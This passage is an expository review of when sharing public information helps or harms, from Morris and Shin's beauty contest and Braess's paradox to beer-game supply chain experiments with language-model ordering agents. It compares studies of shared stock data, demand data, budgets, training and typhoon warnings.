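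More precise private signals always help in this model. More precise public signals also help if *r* is at most 0.5, or if agents have no private information to neglect. An authority that can't make its signal very precise may do best to publish nothing. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because the noise in the monthly ones seemed to make financial markets too volatile.

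### How likely is the harm?

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics and argued that it supports transparency. Because (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is never larger than 1/8, making the public signal more precise can do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of a private signal. If *r* is 5/8 or 7/8 instead of 3/4, the multiple rises to 10⅔. Such a large error seems very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data than any private agent does. Svensson also showed that a public signal is better than none once α exceeds (2*r* − 1)β. That threshold is always below β, so a public signal at least as precise as the private ones is worth publishing whatever the value of *r*.

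In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions but noted that the threshold for publishing anything can be high. At *r* = 0.95, the public signal must be at least 90% as precise as a private one. They also questioned the assumption that errors in private information are independent, since a mistaken conventional wisdom would affect many people at once.

In their example, *r* is 0.5, and half of the error variance in each agent's private signal comes from a misconception that all agents share. The central bank has two sources, one of which reflects the same misconception. If the sources are equally precise, combining them halves the error variance of the published figure. However, the formulas imply that the agents' average squared error is 0.39 with the combined figure and 0.35 if the bank publishes only the source free of the misconception. The combined figure is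 more accurate, but it reinforces a mistake the agents are already making. If the errors were independent, a more precise signal could not do harm at this value of *r*.

The result of this example depends on the numbers chosen. Svensson suggests that the bank's first source should contain only half as much of the misconception, which is what it would contain if the bank simply averaged the private signals. The combined figure then reduces the agents' error to 0.20, so the bank should publish it. By contrast, James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, find that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger if the central bank can also act on the economy directly.

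### When coordination is worth having

The harm in Morris and Shin's model depends on the assumption that matching the others is worth nothing to the group. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, replaced this assumption with a general condition that compares two responses to an expected one-unit rise in the average action. The first is how much an agent changes its own action, which is *r* in the beauty contest. The second is how much it would change its action if all the agents had agreed in advance on the best way for the group to use their information without pooling it.

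Suppose the group would do as well as possible if everyone knew the state. A more precise public signal can still make the group worse off if agents' private incentive to coordinate exceeds the social value of coordination. It can't make the group worse off if the private incentive is positive and no greater than the social value. In the beauty contest, the private incentive is *r* and the social value is zero, so a more precise public signal can do harm.

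With investment, by contrast, a more precise public signal can make the group better off. Suppose each firm earns more from investing when other firms invest more, and raises its own investment by 0.3 units for each unit it expects the average to rise. In Angeletos and Pavan's model, the group would do best if each firm raised its investment by 0.6 units instead, but firms ignore the benefit of their investment to others. A more precise public signal then always helps the group, even though it can make total investment more sensitive to errors in that signal. Volatile investment therefore doesn't show by itself that sharing information did harm.

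Information can also do harm even when people have no wish to coordinate, if it helps them pursue gains that come at others' expense. Suppose each unit of an activity brings a firm either $0 or $4, with equal probability, and costs other firms three-quarters of that amount. Carrying out *k* units costs the firm *k*²/2 dollars. Firms that don't know the return choose 2 units and lose $1 on average. Firms that know it choose 4 units when the return is $4 and none when it is $0. When the return is $4, each firm earns $16, loses $12 to the others' activity and spends $8, for a loss of $4. It loses nothing when the return is $0, so its average loss is $2. Accurate information therefore doubles the average loss, whether firms receive it privately or through a public announcement.

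### More roads, longer journeys

Drivers who learn of a new road can all end up with longer journeys. In Dietrich Braess's classic example, two routes lead to the same destination. One is a narrow road followed by a wide road, and the other is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A narrow road takes 60 minutes if every driver uses it and proportionately less if fewer do, while a wide road always takes 60 minutes. Half the drivers take each route, so every journey takes 30 + 60 = 90 minutes.

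The drivers then discover a link that joins the two narrow roads and takes no time. The first driver to use it needs only about 60 minutes, so the others follow. Once everyone uses both narrow roads, the journey takes 120 minutes, and nobody would save time by going back to a wide road.

*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) shows that this can happen when only some drivers receive the new information. The next table gives one of the paper's examples, converted into drivers and minutes. Roads A and B both lead from home to a junction, C and D both lead from the junction to work, and E runs directly from home to work. At first, 1,300 commuters know only B, C and E, and 400 locals know only A, D and E. The commuters then learn about A from a navigation app.

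| Road | Minutes with *n* drivers | Drivers before | Minutes before | Drivers after | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *n*/40 | 400 | 10 | 600 | 15 |
| B | 15 + *n*/20 | 300 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| C | *n*/15 | 300 | 20 | 600 | 40 |
| D | 40 | 400 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| E | *n*/20 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,100 | 55 |

Everyone's journey takes 50 minutes before the change. A commuter who learns of A can at first get to work in 30 minutes by taking A and C. As others do the same, both roads fill up. The locals find A slower than before and move to E. Some commuters leave E, but it still ends up busier than it was. Everyone now takes 55 minutes, including the commuters who received the information. Telling the locals about B and C as well would leave the journey at 55 minutes.

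Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the paradox cannot occur in a network where every route contains at least one road that no other route uses, or in several such networks joined end to end. They also proved that in any other network, some combination of travel times and prior knowledge produces it. In the example, the route along A and C shares both its roads with other routes, because A also leads to D and C can also follow B. Without E, the network would be two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end, and learning about A could not have slowed the commuters down.

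Few real road networks meet this condition, so the paradox is hard to rule out, but it may still be rare. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open how often real travel times would produce it and whether anyone can detect it in practice. They also show that if travel times rise linearly with traffic, total travel time is at most a third above the lowest total possible for drivers with the same knowledge of the roads. The classic example, with 120 minutes instead of 90, reaches that limit.

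### Many buyers, one forecast

Neither model describes a supply chain, so applying them to one takes some inference. The clearest lesson comes from a variation in which Morris and Shin judge a group by its average action. Averaging partly cancels the errors in private signals, but not the error in a public signal, because every agent shares it. With ten agents and equally precise signals, the group would do best if each agent gave the public signal a weight of only 1/11.

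A supplier with many customers faces a similar problem, because it has to fill the total of their orders. Suppose 100 buyers face the same unknown demand, and each orders what it forecasts. If their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 units, the total has a standard deviation of 100. If they all switch to a shared forecast with a standard deviation of 5, each buyer is twice as accurate, but the standard deviation of the total rises to 500. A supplier that sees the forecast can predict these orders, but it then has to cope when all the buyers correct the same mistake at once. The difference would be smaller in practice, because buyers' own forecasts tend to share some errors.

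The error may also spread to firms that never saw the forecast. In *Introducing Multiplier Effects into a Generalized Beauty Contest* (Hüning and Meub, 2016), some agents act on a public signal first, and the rest learn about it from a later signal. The early movers overreact more than they would if everyone acted at the same time, so the best policy is to inform fewer of them. Suppliers that infer a forecast from their customers' orders seem to be in a similar position to the late movers.

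The beauty contest fits supply chains less well, because retailers that compete by choosing quantities generally want to sell less when their rivals sell more, not match them. Angeletos and Pavan find that a more precise public forecast can still reduce such firms' total profits if each firm cuts its output by more than one unit for every unit it expects the average to rise. The firms would earn more if they relied more on their separate estimates. Among firms that compete on price, a more precise public forecast always raises total profits. *Do Firms Invest in Forecasting Efficiently?* studies supply chains directly and finds that retailers competing in quantities spend too much on forecasting under common pricing schemes, at a substantial cost to the chain.

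Players in the beer game share a goal, so each player's reasons to coordinate are also the team's. In Angeletos and Pavan's models, more accurate information, public or private, always helps a group whose members use it in the way that is best for the group. If the same is true of a four-player chain, the harm that shared sales data did in one laboratory experiment must have come from players misusing the data. The Braess paradox can't explain that harm, because a chain with one firm at each stage has only one route. The paradox could arise where buyers choose among several suppliers, since Acemoglu and colleagues say their results apply to any network in which users compete for congested resources.

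Sharing information publicly can also make supply chains work better. Shamir and Shin, in *Public forecast information sharing in a market with competing supply chains*, find that a retailer can make its forecast credible to its manufacturer by also announcing it to a potential competitor, but not by sharing it privately with the manufacturer. This is presumably because a retailer that exaggerates demand to get more capacity would also encourage the competitor to enter the market.

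A truthful announcement of a shortage is probably riskier than a demand forecast, because in a shortage each buyer can gain only at the others' expense. Suppose the three retailers described earlier, who want 120 units in total from a supplier with 90, all double their orders when they hear of the shortage. If the supplier fills the same fraction of every order, each retailer receives what it would have received without doubling, but the supplier sees orders for 240 units. The announcement could still be worth making if it gives the retailers time to find the missing 30 units elsewhere.

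## Does sharing inventory data steady supply chains run by language models?

Sharing stock data has made some language models' orders steadier in the beer game and others' more erratic. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results, from tests of two DeepSeek models and two OpenAI models. When every agent could see the stock and backlog of all four stages, orders varied less and the chain's costs were lower with each of the four models.

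### Four models, with and without shared stock data

Jiang and colleagues used two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two stronger ones that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. In the main comparison, four copies of the same model ran the four stages. Customers bought between 0 and 8 cases a period, with each number equally likely. As in the standard beer game, each case in stock cost 0.5 a period and each backlogged case cost 1. Each agent was designed to minimise its own cost, not the chain's. A game lasted 20 periods, and each configuration ran 32 times.

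| Model | Mean order variance, own data only | Mean, shared data | Median, own data only | Median, shared data | p | Chain's cost, own data only | Cost, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.4 | 20.2 | 18.7 | 11.1 | <0.001 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 0.042 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 40.4 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 0.044 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 0.018 | 567 | 412 |

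The means fell by much more than the medians. For GPT-5 the mean fell by 56% and the median by 14%, so sharing seems to have helped mainly by preventing a few very erratic runs. The typical GPT-4.1 agent ordered only slightly more steadily with sharing. All four models had room to improve, because customer demand has a variance of about 6.7, and a chain in which every stage keeps a fixed target passes that variance on unchanged.

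Steadier orders did not always mean lower costs. DeepSeek-V3 with shared data ordered more steadily than DeepSeek-R1 without it, but its supply chain cost more (585 against 487). In both model families, switching to the stronger model saved more than giving the weaker model the data. Without sharing, order variance rose significantly upstream for every model. Jiang and colleagues show the growth from stage to stage only in charts, so it is hard to say how much of it sharing removed.

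The p-values in the table come from a rank-based test. A t-test on the means gave 0.067 for GPT-4.1 and at most 0.029 for the other three. The two DeepSeek values match one-sided t-tests, while the human results printed beside them are two-sided. A two-sided test would raise DeepSeek-R1's p-value from 0.029 to about 0.056. The DeepSeek tests also appear to treat all 128 agents in each condition as independent, although they belonged to only 32 chains. The human experiments had the same problem.

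Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models use shared data more consistently than people do and order far more steadily. The second claim is true of their data. The standard deviation of order variance was between 9 and 90 for the models, and in the thousands for the students in Texas and Wisconsin. But the models played for 20 periods, while the Minnesota game that the students replicated ran for 48 weeks, so the models' orders had less time to run out of control.

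### One stronger model in a weaker team

A firm can upgrade its ordering software even if its partners don't. To test the effect, Jiang and colleagues teamed one stronger model with three weaker ones and tried the stronger model at each stage of the supply chain in turn.

Without shared data, using a stronger model for just the wholesaler, distributor or factory reduced that role's own cost but raised the chain's total above that of four weaker models. Only a stronger model for the retailer reduced the chain's total, and it did so slightly. With shared data, this pattern disappeared. Four stronger models with shared data had the lowest total cost.

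One stage could gain at the chain's expense. Suppose a distributor carries six fewer cases, which saves it 3 a period, but as a result owes the wholesaler two more cases on average, which costs it 2. The distributor is better off by 1. If the wholesaler and the retailer then owe two more cases each, their combined costs rise by 4, and the chain is worse off by 3.

Jiang and colleagues give two explanations for the pattern. One is that the agents underweight the supply line, so a cleverer agent with only local data reacts more sharply to the wrong signals. Their regressions found underweighting in all 24 combinations of model family, team and information (p < 0.001). But 12 of those combinations had shared data, and the pattern disappeared when data was shared, so underweighting can't explain it by itself. The published p-values don't show whether sharing reduced the underweighting.

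The other explanation is self-interest. An abstract of the same work, *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (2026), makes the strongest claim, crediting sharing with "synchronizing local and system-level objectives".

### Did sharing change what the agents wanted?

Sharing data did not change how each firm's costs were calculated. A distributor that owed two cases paid 2 a period whether or not it could see the wholesaler's inventory, and it still paid nothing for the retailer's backlog. In the inventory models discussed earlier, firms with opposed interests and full information stayed inefficient until a contract changed what they paid. If sharing data alone aligned incentives here, that would contradict those models.

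Better prediction would produce the same result. A distributor that can predict a large order can carry little stock without running short, which lowers its own costs and helps everyone downstream. The cost pattern that Jiang and colleagues read as selfishness would disappear without the distributor becoming any less selfish.

The inference that the agents acted out of self-interest is also weak. It rests on a stage's own cost falling while the chain's total cost rose. An agent that wanted to help the whole chain but could see only its own stock might well produce the same figures by mistake.

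The prompts also differed in their instructions. They told each agent to decide "solely" on its own state when data wasn't shared, and to use the data "to make globally optimal decisions" when it was. Both versions gave the aim as minimising "the cost", without specifying whose. The agents' goals may therefore have shifted towards the chain's because of the prompt's wording rather than the stock figures. The experiment can't separate these explanations without two more groups, one given the data without the "globally optimal" instruction and one given that instruction without the data.

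In Croson and Donohue's experiments with people, and in later replications, players earned more when their team's total cost fell, so there was no conflict of interest for shared data to remove. Sharing data still made their orders somewhat steadier. This suggests that shared data helps by improving prediction, at least among people.

### Agents that share a goal

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* reruns nine published operations experiments with language models in place of people, to test whether the models could stand in for human subjects. For the beer game, the prompt again set a team goal, asking each agent to minimise the team's cost. Eleven teams played 48 weeks in each condition. The study used 11 models, none of them a dedicated reasoning model.

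Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini ordered significantly more steadily with shared data. The study required a one-sided p-value below 0.01, a strict threshold that the Minnesota experiment and both its replications would have missed. The other models may therefore have missed it simply because the effect was modest.

For many of the models, though, the results by role look worse than that. With 11 models and four roles there are 44 comparisons. Shared data made orders significantly steadier in nine of them. In 16, the one-sided p-value was above 0.99, which means that orders were significantly *less* steady with the data, by the same standard. LLaMA-8B and Qwen-7B, two of the smaller models, became more erratic in all four roles. (The appendix also gives LLaMA-70B a p-value of 0.0042 in favour of sharing, but the main results count it as a failure, and the results by role agree with them.)

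When inventory data was shared, GPT-4's orders became steadier at the retailer and the wholesaler, but its distributors and factories placed some very erratic orders. This was roughly the opposite of the result with people in Minnesota, where distributors accounted for most of the improvement. Across all roles, the effect was not significant (p = 0.96). According to Jiang and colleagues, Samuel Kirshner had already repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in 2024 and also found no significant effect (p = 0.573).

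DeepSeek-V3's results are the hardest to explain. It benefited more clearly than any other model in the first experiment, where its agents were selfish, but in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, where they had the team's goal, only its retailers improved significantly. GPT-4o mini also had the team's goal and improved in every role, which counts against one possible explanation, that sharing helped the selfish agents because they had more conflict to overcome.

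Other differences could matter just as much. The second study had about a third as many teams, and its prompts didn't ask for globally optimal decisions. It also showed agents one another's inventory position, which is stock plus supply line, instead of stock and backlog. A wholesaler with no stock and 20 cases on the way then looks the same to the distributor as one with 20 cases in stock, so the distributor can't tell which is about to over-order.

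The answer may also depend on temperature, a parameter that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* reports how often Qwen-32B reproduced the human effects in nine experiments at different temperatures. Temperature made little difference in six of them, but the beer game was one of the three exceptions. Jiang and colleagues used a single temperature and justified this choice with evidence from other kinds of experiment.

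### Cautious agents and bold ones

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* whether the value of shared data depends on an agent's attitude to risk. They built a model that looks up passages from supply chain training material before answering, and had it play a 24-period beer game with customer demand between 0 and 8. Only the retailer knew that range. Each stage had a capacity of 20 cases a period.

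The prompts created three kinds of agent. Cautious agents had to hold more stock, order early and avoid running out "at all costs". Bold agents had to put profit first, keep stock low, and order and adjust more often. Neutral agents had to balance the two costs. With sharing, each stage could see its supplier's stock, backlog and delivery time, but nothing about its customer. The factory has no supplier, so it received no new information.

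The table gives the published figures for variance amplification. They appear to be multiples of the variance of customer demand, so they accumulate from stage to stage.

| Agents | Data | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Own only | 6.08 | 74.4 | 2,389 | 54,216 |
| | Shared | 4.80 | 19.1 | 37.1 | 378 |
| Neutral | Own only | 0.93 | 4.79 | 13.8 | 109 |
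| | Shared | 0.78 | 0.78 | 4.53 | 6.34 |
| Bold | Own only | 1.46 | 6.13 | 20.4 | 246 |
| | Shared | 2.38 | 9.27 | 19.9 | 112 |

An exchange that Wang and colleagues print from a cautious chain suggests how such numbers arise. In the seventh period, customers had most recently bought 2 cases, but the retailer ordered 12, the wholesaler 60, the distributor 112 and the factory 256. The distributor worked out that it needed 320 cases and subtracted the 208 that the factory would still owe it. However, it wrongly assumed that the wholesaler would go on ordering 60 cases every period. The factory had 240 cases in stock and owed 228, apparently because it could ship only 20 at a time, so ordering more could not have made the beer arrive any faster.

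For cautious and neutral agents, sharing reduced the variance of orders at every stage. For bold agents, it increased the variance at the retailer and the wholesaler. Wang and colleagues suggest that a taste for risk leads agents to overreact to extra information, but the wholesaler's orders probably varied more because the retailer's did, not because it overreacted. The wholesaler's own amplification ratio, which is its variance divided by the retailer's, fell slightly with sharing, from 4.2 to 3.9. Only the bold retailer amplified more with the data than without, and its prompt had told it to adjust its strategy often.

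The amplification ratio also qualifies the improvement among neutral agents. The variance of the distributor's orders fell by two-thirds, but the orders it received were also much steadier, and it amplified their variance more than before. Its ratio doubled from 2.9 to 5.8.

Wang and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor any test of significance, so it is unclear how much of this would replicate. The very large reductions for cautious agents are unlikely to be due to chance, but the changes for bold agents, none larger than a factor of 2.2, could easily be. The paper also gives no costs for this experiment.

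### Newer models and a message board

Supply chains run by language models can behave very differently in two runs with identical settings. Long and colleagues treat this as a bullwhip effect in its own right, because the agents add variation to their orders even when customer demand and the state of the chain are held fixed. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) replayed three games with the same model and customer demand, and the variance of one stage's orders changed by a factor of up to 17.

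In *MANGO Arena*, Amar used small models from the current generation (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash), whereas the models in the studies above have all been superseded. Each agent ran one of four companies for 12 periods and was scored on that company's cash plus the value of its inventory. Customers bought about 12 units a period, and sales that a company couldn't fill were lost rather than backlogged. The agents saw only their own company's data, but each could post a short public message every period.

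The agents used the board mostly to share their own orders, stock and forecasts. For each model, a keyword search found between 170 and 207 such messages out of 288. Orders still swung, and even without a disruption, the retailers' orders had on average between 7 and 18 times the variance of customer demand. A simple program that ordered whatever its customer had just ordered kept that ratio at 1 and met all the demand.

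Judging by the reasons they gave, the agents took account of goods on the way, so forgetting the supply line doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Instead, they let their stock run down and then reordered in bulk. A typical GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. This is order batching, one of Lee and colleagues' four causes, and it appeared even though placing an order cost nothing extra. Data on a neighbour's stock might help an agent anticipate a large order, but sharing them gives the neighbour no reason to stop ordering in bulk.

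Every game had the board, so these results don't show that the messages were useless. The orders might have been worse without it, and Amar plans to test this by running games without the board. The pilot had three games per condition, and results varied so much between reruns that the comparison will need many more.

Nobody seems to have repeated Jiang and colleagues' comparison with current models. Sharing could matter less as models improve, since an agent that correctly predicts stable demand can keep a fixed target without data from anyone else. The results for the four models in that experiment don't settle the question, because sharing cut the chain's cost more with the stronger GPT model than with the weaker one (27% against 9%), but less with the stronger DeepSeek model (16% against 22%).

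### Exchanging proposals instead of data

The agents in *MANGO Arena* could have used the board to agree on a plan, but the keyword search found only 13 messages that looked like attempts to coordinate. According to Jiang and colleagues, the agents in *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schoepf and colleagues, 2026) seek a consensus in order to reduce the bullwhip effect. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier research, that agents that negotiate with one another can reduce the effect.

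A stock figure describes the present, so whoever receives it still has to guess what the sender will do next. Proposals deal with this coordination risk directly because they are about the orders themselves. For example, the wholesaler can offer to take 9 cases this week and 9 the next, and the distributor can reply that 7 and 11 would suit it better because its own delivery is late.

Negotiation can also change agents' decisions directly, rather than only informing them as shared data does. Two agents that already know each other's stock can still gain by agreeing to spread a large order over several weeks, so successful negotiation is poor evidence that sharing data helps. A fair test would need a control group whose agents see the same figures but can't make proposals.

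Proposals also have weaknesses. Four agents that all mistake a surge in orders for a surge in demand can agree on a plan to brew far too much beer. And if each agent minimises its own cost, it may not keep to a proposal unless something makes it binding. For example, a wholesaler that expects a shortage could promise to order 9 cases in return for priority, and then order 14.

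## Which information should language-model agents receive, and how much?

Some language-model agents order better with one current sales figure than with several weeks of sales data. Long and colleagues tested this by adding a central program, or "orchestrator", to a beer game played by language models. The program had access to data from the whole chain and could pass it to the agents, but it placed no orders. Customer demand followed the standard pattern, rising once from 4 cases a week to 8.

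The table gives average total costs over 20 weeks. The last two columns refer to a cap on what each agent could spend on orders.

| Model | No sharing | Current customer demand | Change | Budget only | Budget and demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | −18% | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | −25% | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 678 | −7% | 708 | 652 |
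| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | −38% | 4,351 | – |

(The appendix attributes the Qwen figures to a different model, Qwen2.5 3B.)

GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the four models, gained much more when the program sent five weeks of customer demand with an analysis of its volatility. Its cost fell to 2,171, 69% below the cost without sharing. More advanced models did worse with this added information than with current demand alone, though Long and colleagues don't say by how much.

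The prompt may explain some of this. The agent has to start its answer with the order and write nothing after it, so a model that doesn't reason before answering has no room for calculations. A ready-made analysis gives it some of the results. A stronger model can do its own calculations, and the analysis may mislead it. In the second week after the rise, the last five weeks of purchases are 4, 4, 4, 8 and 8. Their standard deviation is about 2, although purchases will never change again, and an agent that adds safety stock to cover this volatility will order too much. The agents received the history and the analysis together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

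Long and colleagues also report that data on stock and the supply line brought limited benefits and often made the bullwhip effect worse. They give no figures for this, and other studies have found the opposite.

Some of the gains from sharing current demand may be due to chance, since Long and colleagues publish no significance tests. In a longer version of the game, the standard deviation of GPT-5 mini's costs was 45% of the mean. At 30 games per condition, that gives the difference between two averages a standard error of about 11%, so GPT-5 mini's 18% gain and Qwen's 7% are not clearly distinguishable from zero. Llama's 25% gain is probably real, and GPT-4o mini's 38% almost certainly is, because the standard deviation of its costs was only 13% of the mean. The test also favoured sharing, because demand changed in a single step, the pattern with which sales data most clearly helped people.

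### Variation that customers don't cause

Long and colleagues ran a 25-week version of the game 30 times with the same customers, prompts and settings to measure how much the results varied. GPT-5 mini's games cost 3,927 on average, but one cost 8,644. The standard deviation of costs was 26% of the mean for Qwen-3 4B and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. Long and colleagues call the growth of this run-to-run variation from stage to stage and week to week the "agent bullwhip".

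To separate it from the ordinary kind, they split the variance of an agent's orders in a given week into two parts:

total variance = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance between runs with the same demand

For example, a wholesaler might order 6 cases in one run and 10 in another when sales are flat, and 14 and 18 when sales are rising. The average orders for the two sales patterns, 8 and 16, have a variance of 16, which is due to demand. Orders within each pattern have a variance of 4, which is due to the agent's inconsistency. The total variance is 20.

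Long and colleagues argue that sharing demand data mainly reduces the part due to demand. Their equations imply that it should also limit the damage from inconsistency, although they don't draw this conclusion. In their model, each agent follows an order-up-to policy but makes a random error in its target every week. An agent that sets its target one case too high orders one case too many, then one too few the week after. If the next agent sees only orders, it mistakes the extra case for higher demand and revises its forecast. If it also sees what customers bought, it passes the extra case on without changing its forecast.

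The difference grows over four stages. Suppose deliveries take two weeks, forecasts move a tenth of the way towards the latest figure each week, and each agent's error has a variance of 1. Without demand sharing, the errors give the factory's orders a variance of at least 20.9. With it, the variance is still at least 8, because sales data don't reduce the errors themselves.

This is only a calculation, since Long and colleagues don't report whether sharing demand made the language models' results more consistent between runs. They did show that inconsistency is enough to produce a bullwhip. When customers bought 4 cases every week, Qwen's orders still differed between runs. The differences were slight at the retailer but much larger upstream and later in the game.

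Inconsistency also makes other effects hard to measure. Amar tested how a fire at the most upstream company affected a chain run by GPT-6 Luna. In one set of games the fire hardly changed the variance of the factory's orders, but in a repeat with the same customers it multiplied that variance by about six. Part of the difference came from failed calls to the model, which the software had treated as decisions to order nothing. However, the games with the fire had no failed calls in either set, and their results still differed widely.

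### Votes, budgets and training

Long and colleagues tried to make Qwen's orders more consistent by asking for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but large differences between runs remained. Using the median gave similar results.

They conclude that the model lacks a sound ordering policy. That may be true, but a policy that was merely bad would fail in the same way every time. A vote can also fail because two answers are almost equally common. If the model answers 8 in 35% of cases and 16 in 33%, with the rest widely scattered, 16 will still win a vote over 100 answers about 40% of the time. The supply chain then amplifies the difference between an order of 8 and an order of 16.

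Budgets worked better, cutting costs in the 20-week game by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama, but by only 3% for Qwen. Once GPT-5 mini had a budget, adding current demand data saved less than 1% more, so the two measures seem to have prevented the same over-ordering. In the 25-week game, a budget reduced Qwen's average cost by 22% and the variation between runs from 26% of the mean to 12%. That budget was twice customers' total purchases, so setting one requires a reasonable estimate of future demand.

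Long and colleagues got a larger improvement from further training. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat decisions that led to low costs in practice games. They trained one copy of Qwen on games in all four roles, then let it run each stage using only that stage's data. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, its worst result from 2,847 to 1,353, and the variation between runs from 26% to 13%.

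Training a separate model for each stage, using only that stage's costs, gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of system-wide cost information, but their best results, reported above, came from a version that also scored each decision by the agent's own later costs. The main remaining difference is that the successful model had learned from all four stages. If firms agreed to pool their experience in training, they might therefore need to share less data afterwards.

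### Sharing with one neighbour

Firms that won't share data with the whole supply chain might still share it with one partner. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared no sharing, full sharing, and sharing within a single pair of neighbours (retailer and wholesaler, wholesaler and distributor, or distributor and factory). Each agent minimised its own cost. The models were DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B, and each configuration ran 32 times, with 20 periods per run.

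The three-page abstract reports that partial sharing can bring benefits comparable to those of full sharing, but the results it includes don't test this. Its only table compares the models under each sharing arrangement. For instance, DeepSeek's orders varied less than Llama's whether or not the agents shared data. Its chart compares mixed teams with an all-Qwen team. The text also reports that sharing significantly reduced order variance in every configuration, but gives no variances for the different sharing arrangements.

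Two reductions can both be statistically significant and still differ in size. If full sharing cut the variance by 50% and sharing between a single pair cut it by 20%, both results could differ significantly from no sharing. The three pairs are also unlikely to do equally well. When only the distributor and the factory share data, the retailer and the wholesaler order with the same information as before, so the distributor still faces any swings in orders they create. Sharing between the retailer and the wholesaler could steady the orders that everyone upstream receives.

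The mixed teams are better documented. Jiang and colleagues started with four Llama agents and replaced the two that shared data with DeepSeek or Qwen agents. The chain's order variance then came close to that of an all-Qwen team. This is stronger evidence for the value of better models than for the value of partial sharing. According to an earlier abstract of *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, the gain from a stronger model has an upper limit.

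### A warning that may be wrong

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* tests information about an event that may never happen, unlike sales and stock figures, which describe the past. An overseas factory ships goods through a port to an importer, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. On day 11, all four agents learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days. On day 15 the chance changes to 70% or 30%, and on day 16 they learn whether the port will close the next day. The probabilities are accurate, so the port closes after 70% of the 70% warnings and 30% of the 30% warnings.

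The agents were two Claude models (Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) and two GPT models (GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol), all newer than those in Long and colleagues' experiments. In each chain, the same model ran all four stages, aiming to minimise the chain's total cost. For comparison, each chain also faced the same risk without warning before day 16.

The table shows how much the warnings changed the chain's cost. The ordering rule in the top row adds the expected shortage to the importer's target only. The study reports the figures for a correct 70% warning and a correct 30% warning, and the figures for the false alarm and the missed closure follow from its averages.

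| Chain | 70% warning, port closes | 70% warning, port stays open (false alarm) | 30% warning, port closes (missed closure) | 30% warning, port stays open | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering rule | −25 | +26 | −28 | +20 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +10 | +29 | −5 | +28 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +6 | +57 | +5 | +43 | +26 |
| Opus 5.5 | +68 | +63 | +62 | +55 | +62 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | +204 | +161 | +156 | +144 | +169 |

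False alarms cost every chain money, as expected of any precaution, but the Opus and Sonnet chains also lost money when the port did close. Their average loss is statistically significant (p = 0.002), and the warnings raised their costs on all ten demand paths. The losses for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. The experiment used one prompt and a low reasoning setting, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

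Most of the damage came from orders placed before the update, because the agents couldn't cancel them and had to store what they had bought after a false alarm. Under the 50% warning, the rule's chain ordered 12 extra units in total, Terra's about the same, Sonnet's 22, Sol's 23 and Opus's 37. When the chance fell to 30%, the rule ordered 1.9 units less than usual that day, while Sonnet's agents still ordered 5.4 more.

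The retailers and wholesalers run by Sol, Opus and Sonnet also stocked up, although only the importer depends directly on the port. Sonnet's wholesaler used up the importer's stock just as the port closed, and in the runs with a correct 70% warning, the importer's backlog was three times what it would have been without the warning. The ordering rule also lost money if all four stages built a buffer.

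This suggests sending the warning only to the importer, or telling the others that the importer will handle it, but the study tested neither option. The possible benefit is small. Over 1,000 demand paths, the best version of the rule, with a buffer of half the expected shortage, cut the chain's costs by 6 per run. Those costs were about 594 with the port open and 709 with it closed.

### Why the stock-data results conflict

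Long and colleagues advise firms to be selective about sharing data with agents, partly because sharing stock data often worsened the bullwhip effect. In a larger study by Jiang and colleagues, however, sharing stock data lowered order variance for every model tested. The table shows both results alongside the experiment in which most models gained nothing.

| Study | Agents' goal | Customer demand | Data shared | Result |
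|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Total cost | One step, not announced | Stock and supply line combined, or supply line | Little benefit, often more bullwhip |
| *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* | Team's cost | 0 to 8, announced | Stock and supply line combined | Significantly steadier orders for 2 of 11 models |
| Jiang and colleagues | Own cost | 0 to 8, announced | Stock and backlog | Steadier orders for all 4 models |

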